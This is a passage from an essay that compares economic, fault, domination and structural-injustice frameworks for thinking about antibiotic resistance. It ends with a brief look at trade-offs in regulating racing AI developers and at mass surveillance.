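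An economist will notice that the people who decide to use an antibiotic don't pay for the resistance it causes. Suppose a course of tablets costs $5, does the patient $10 worth of good, and does $8 worth of harm to future patients. The patient gains $5 by taking it, but society as a whole loses $3. Companies also have little reason to develop new antibiotics, because doctors keep the best ones in reserve, which keeps sales low. The American company Achaogen won approval for a new antibiotic in 2018 and went bankrupt less than a year later. England's health service now pays the makers of some new antibiotics a fixed annual fee, however little it uses them.

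A tax of 8 would correct the patient's incentive, but the drug could still go to the wrong person, because willingness to pay depends on how much money people have. The tax raises the price to 13. A rich patient who values a slightly quicker recovery at 14 will still buy the tablets, while a poor patient with pneumonia who has only 10 to spend cannot.

An account of structural injustice helps us see that people in poor countries catch more infections because they lack clean water and good hospitals, and that they often can't get newer drugs when the older ones fail. The Global Antibiotic Research and Development Partnership, a non-profit, estimated in 2025 that only about 7% of people with one group of highly resistant infections in eight low- and middle-income countries got a suitable antibiotic. But the account is less useful for understanding the death of a prosperous man of 75 from a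 resistant infection after a hip operation, because he belongs to no oppressed group. People like him will make up a growing share of the deaths.

Some people are at fault for antibiotic resistance. In 2007 Joakim Larsson and colleagues tested water from a treatment plant near Hyderabad, India, that served about 90 drug factories. The concentration of one common antibiotic was higher than doctors aim for in a patient's blood. Factories that release waste like this are breeding resistant bacteria, and their owners could find that out. But most people who add to resistance were only treating an illness, so if injustice requires a culprit, many victims of resistance have not suffered an injustice.

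The villagers downstream from those factories are also at the mercy of people they don't control, so domination is a good description of their situation. It doesn't describe the rest of the problem well, because a resistant infection in London may result from treating thousands of strangers on several continents, none of whom had any power over the person it kills.

| Way of looking at it | What it brings out | What it tends to leave out | Typical remedy |
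|---|---|---|---|
| Accident and misuse | Needless prescriptions and poor hygiene | Resistance that comes from correct use | Guidelines and better tests |
| Incentives | Users who don't bear the cost, and companies that can't profit from a reserve drug | Who can afford the remedy | Taxes, rules for farms, fixed fees for new drugs |
| Structural injustice | Higher death rates and worse treatment in poor places | Victims who belong to no disadvantaged group | Clean water, hospitals and affordable drugs |
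| Fault | Polluters and negligent hospitals | Harm from treatment that was fully justified | Fines and compensation |
| Domination | Neighbours who cannot refuse polluted water | Harm from countless people who each have almost no power | A say for neighbours in what factories may release |

All five start from resistance, so they all miss deaths caused by a lack of antibiotics. A child who dies of ordinary pneumonia because the village has none doesn't appear in the figures for resistance. The GBD team estimated that better care for severe infections and better access to antibiotics could prevent 92 million deaths between 2025 and 2050, more than twice the 39 million it expected resistance to cause. Someone who asked only how to reduce resistance might make antibiotics harder to get and never count the people who died without them.

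### Putting the same questions to the critics

Critics of a framework usually have one of their own, and it deserves the same treatment.

People who study incentives often take the present distribution of power and money as their starting point. They can show that a poor country spends too little on clean water, given how much resistance clean water would prevent, but they may not ask why the country has so little to spend. Jones reports that by 2018 developing countries were spending an average of more than 10% of their revenues on debt repayments, and a few were spending as much as 70%. An economist could easily include debt in the analysis, but nothing in the idea of an externality would prompt them to. Battistoni's criticism that the word "externality" hides the power to impose costs on others is partly a complaint about this omission.

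A framework based on justice can miss a danger that threatens everyone alike, particularly if it counts a harm as an injustice only when some group is favoured. It also gives little help in comparing probabilities. Suppose a government can remove only one of two dangers. The first has a 10% chance of killing 1,000 people in a poor district that the government has neglected for decades. The second has a 1% chance of killing 100,000 people from every part of society. The expected number of deaths is 100 from the first and 1,000 from the second. The neglected district has a special complaint, which may justify giving its deaths extra weight. But we have to estimate the probabilities before we can judge whether they deserve ten times the weight, and theories of injustice don't provide those estimates.

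Looking for fault has the opposite weakness to looking at incentives. It directs attention to the factory that broke the rules and away from the far larger number of people who followed them. It can also reduce the information available, because a hospital that expects to be punished for every resistant infection has a reason not to test for resistance. Estlund's wide definition of fault, which includes omissions and the wrongs of people now dead, covers more cases, but it still leaves out the resistance that justified prescriptions contribute to.

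The idea of domination draws attention to dangers before they have hurt anyone, which no death count can do. But it doesn't measure how large those dangers are. A neighbour with an unguarded swimming pool and a company with a dangerous virus both have power over other people's safety, so we need a separate estimate of the risks to see that the virus matters more.

The five questions have omissions too. Academics wrote nearly all the criticism they come from, and several of these academics work in the same few universities they criticize. Four of the questions are only about harms and remedies. Only Jasanoff's question, about who benefits, would prompt someone to consider that a new medicine might save lives, or that a year's delay could lead to deaths.

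### Using several frameworks together

Combining frameworks works well when they answer different questions about the same problem. For the Hyderabad factories, incentives explain why the pollution happens, since cleaning the water costs money and rivals may not do it. The search for fault identifies who should pay for the damage, and the idea of domination is a reason to give the villagers a say in what the factories may release. A government could act on all three at once. Jones makes a similar case for climate policy, where a plan to close coal mines can include retraining for the miners. Jones thinks this is both fairer and more effective, because countries and communities resist plans that ignore their interests.

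Sometimes the frameworks' recommendations conflict. Many countries forbid pharmacies to sell antibiotics without a prescription, which is a sensible way to reduce misuse. In a district with no doctor, the rule may leave people with no legal way to get them. A government can reduce this conflict by training local health workers to diagnose common infections and supply the drugs. That costs money, and until the workers are in place, someone has to decide whether to enforce the rule.

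Other conflicts are harder to reduce. In the 2013 model of racing AI teams by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, cutting the number of teams from five to two lowers the chance of disaster from 67% to 42%, if the teams know one another's capabilities and would hate to lose. A government that cared only about this danger might therefore license two companies and close the rest. But those two would control a technology on which everyone else depended, and the public might find them harder to resist than five weaker ones. Cremer and Kemp see the same difficulty in Bostrom's suggestion that the world might need constant surveillance of everyone to prevent a technological catastrophe. Surveillance that might stop a terrorist would also be very useful to a dictator.

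In such cases another framework is unlikely to help, because people already know what they would give up with each choice. They have to decide how much extra danger they would accept to keep power dispersed. Engineers can estimate the danger, but that doesn't entitle them to choose for everyone the decision would affect.
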